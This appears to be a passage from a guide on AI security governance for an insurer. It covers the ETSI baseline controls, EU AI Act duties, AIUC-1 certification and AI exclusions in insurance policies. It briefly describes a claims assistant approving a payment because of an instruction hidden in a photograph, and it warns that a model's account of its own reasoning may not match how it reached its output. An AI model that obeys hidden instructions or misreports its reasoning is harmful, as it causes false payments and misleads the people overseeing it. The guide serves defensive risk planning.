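- **Assumptions:** the ranges for attempts, chance of success and loss, who estimated them, and when.
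- **Choices:** the defences bought, those left out, and the remaining loss at which each would pay for itself.
- **Tests:** the date, model version, number of attempts and type of attack, including any failures.
- **Residual risk:** the largest loss the insurer has agreed to accept, and the name of the person who agreed to it.

AIUC advises against using a model's account of its own reasoning as evidence, because that account may not match how the model reached its output. Records of files read, tools called, permissions used and approvals given are more reliable, and the insurer's logs already contain them.

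### The minimum set by ETSI

ETSI adopted its baseline on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The baseline is not a law, but a regulator or customer can ask an organisation to follow it. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| What ETSI asks of an organisation running an AI system | Status | Where it fits in the insurer's plan |
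|---|---|---|
| Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Required | Least privilege |
| Choose controls by considerations that include cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk | Required | The ranking |
| Test before deployment | Required | Tests before launch |
| Use independent security testers | Recommended | Adaptive test before automatic payments |
| Log the actions of the system and its users | Required | Basics |
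| Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour | Recommended | Count of attacks and yearly review |
| Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Required | Stop switch and recovery drill |

ETSI also requires organisations to check and clean data and inputs. File handling may meet that requirement without a classifier, although an auditor could disagree. The standard states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an organisation applies controls, so stating the residual risk honestly is consistent with it.

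### The EU AI Act

The Act's security duties fall mainly on systems it classes as high-risk, which Article 15 requires to be suitably robust and secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The EU has changed the timetable for high-risk systems since that paper, so a deployer should take the start dates from the current text of the Act.

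The insurance entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An assistant that settles motor claims is probably not on the list, but a tool that ranks job applicants probably is. ETSI notes that an organisation running a system can be a deployer under the Act and also become a provider if it changes the system. Providers have more duties, so before it adapts a model, the insurer should ask a lawyer which role it has.

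### AIUC-1 certification

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The July 2026 version includes limits on data access, tests by outside attackers, restrictions on unsafe tool calls, activity logs and a plan for security breaches. Outside experts must test tool calls at least every three months.

The standard also includes real-time filtering of inputs. An insurer that needed the certificate to win a customer might therefore have to buy screening earlier than its place in the ranking. It should first check which requirements apply to its system, and count the profit from that customer towards the classifier's value.

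A supplier's certificate is useful evidence, but it may not cover the product a deployer is buying. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the AIUC-1 standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Its founders argue that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would cost them money. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest results.

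Nobody has yet shown that certified organisations suffer fewer incidents. Koyejo, whose laboratory contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that large long-term comparisons don't exist.

### Insurance for AI losses

An organisation can also insure against some of the residual risk, but cover may be getting harder to find. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an American lawyer who has seen more insurers file with state regulators to use three standard AI exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. According to the law firm Fenwick, this exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

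The exclusion is optional, so a deployer should check whether its policy contains it. It probably matters more for the museum, whose assistant might misread a medicine label, than for the claims assistant, whose main losses are leaked records and false payments.

Cyber policies may still cover some AI losses, including privacy claims over biometric technology and business interruption, according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm. The claims company should ask its insurer in writing whether it is covered for a payment that its software approved because of an instruction hidden in a photograph. An insurer could argue that nobody broke into the system and that the company authorised the payment itself.
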